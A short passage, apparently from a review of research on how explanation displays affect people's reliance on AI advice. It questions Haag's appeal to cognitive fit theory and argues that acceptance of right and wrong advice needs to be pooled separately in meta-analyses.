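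Haag explains the remaining differences with cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when information comes in a form that suits their task. The theory may be right, but Haag did not measure how well any explanation suited its task. Differences in the AI's accuracy between studies could also explain some of the disagreement.

On the other hand, similar results for accuracy can hide different behaviour. In a meta-analysis of accuracy, the dashboard in He and colleagues' loan experiment would count as a small benefit, even though it made people much more likely to give up right answers. Researchers would have to pool people's acceptance of right advice and of wrong advice separately to find out whether displays change reliance more in some situations than in others.
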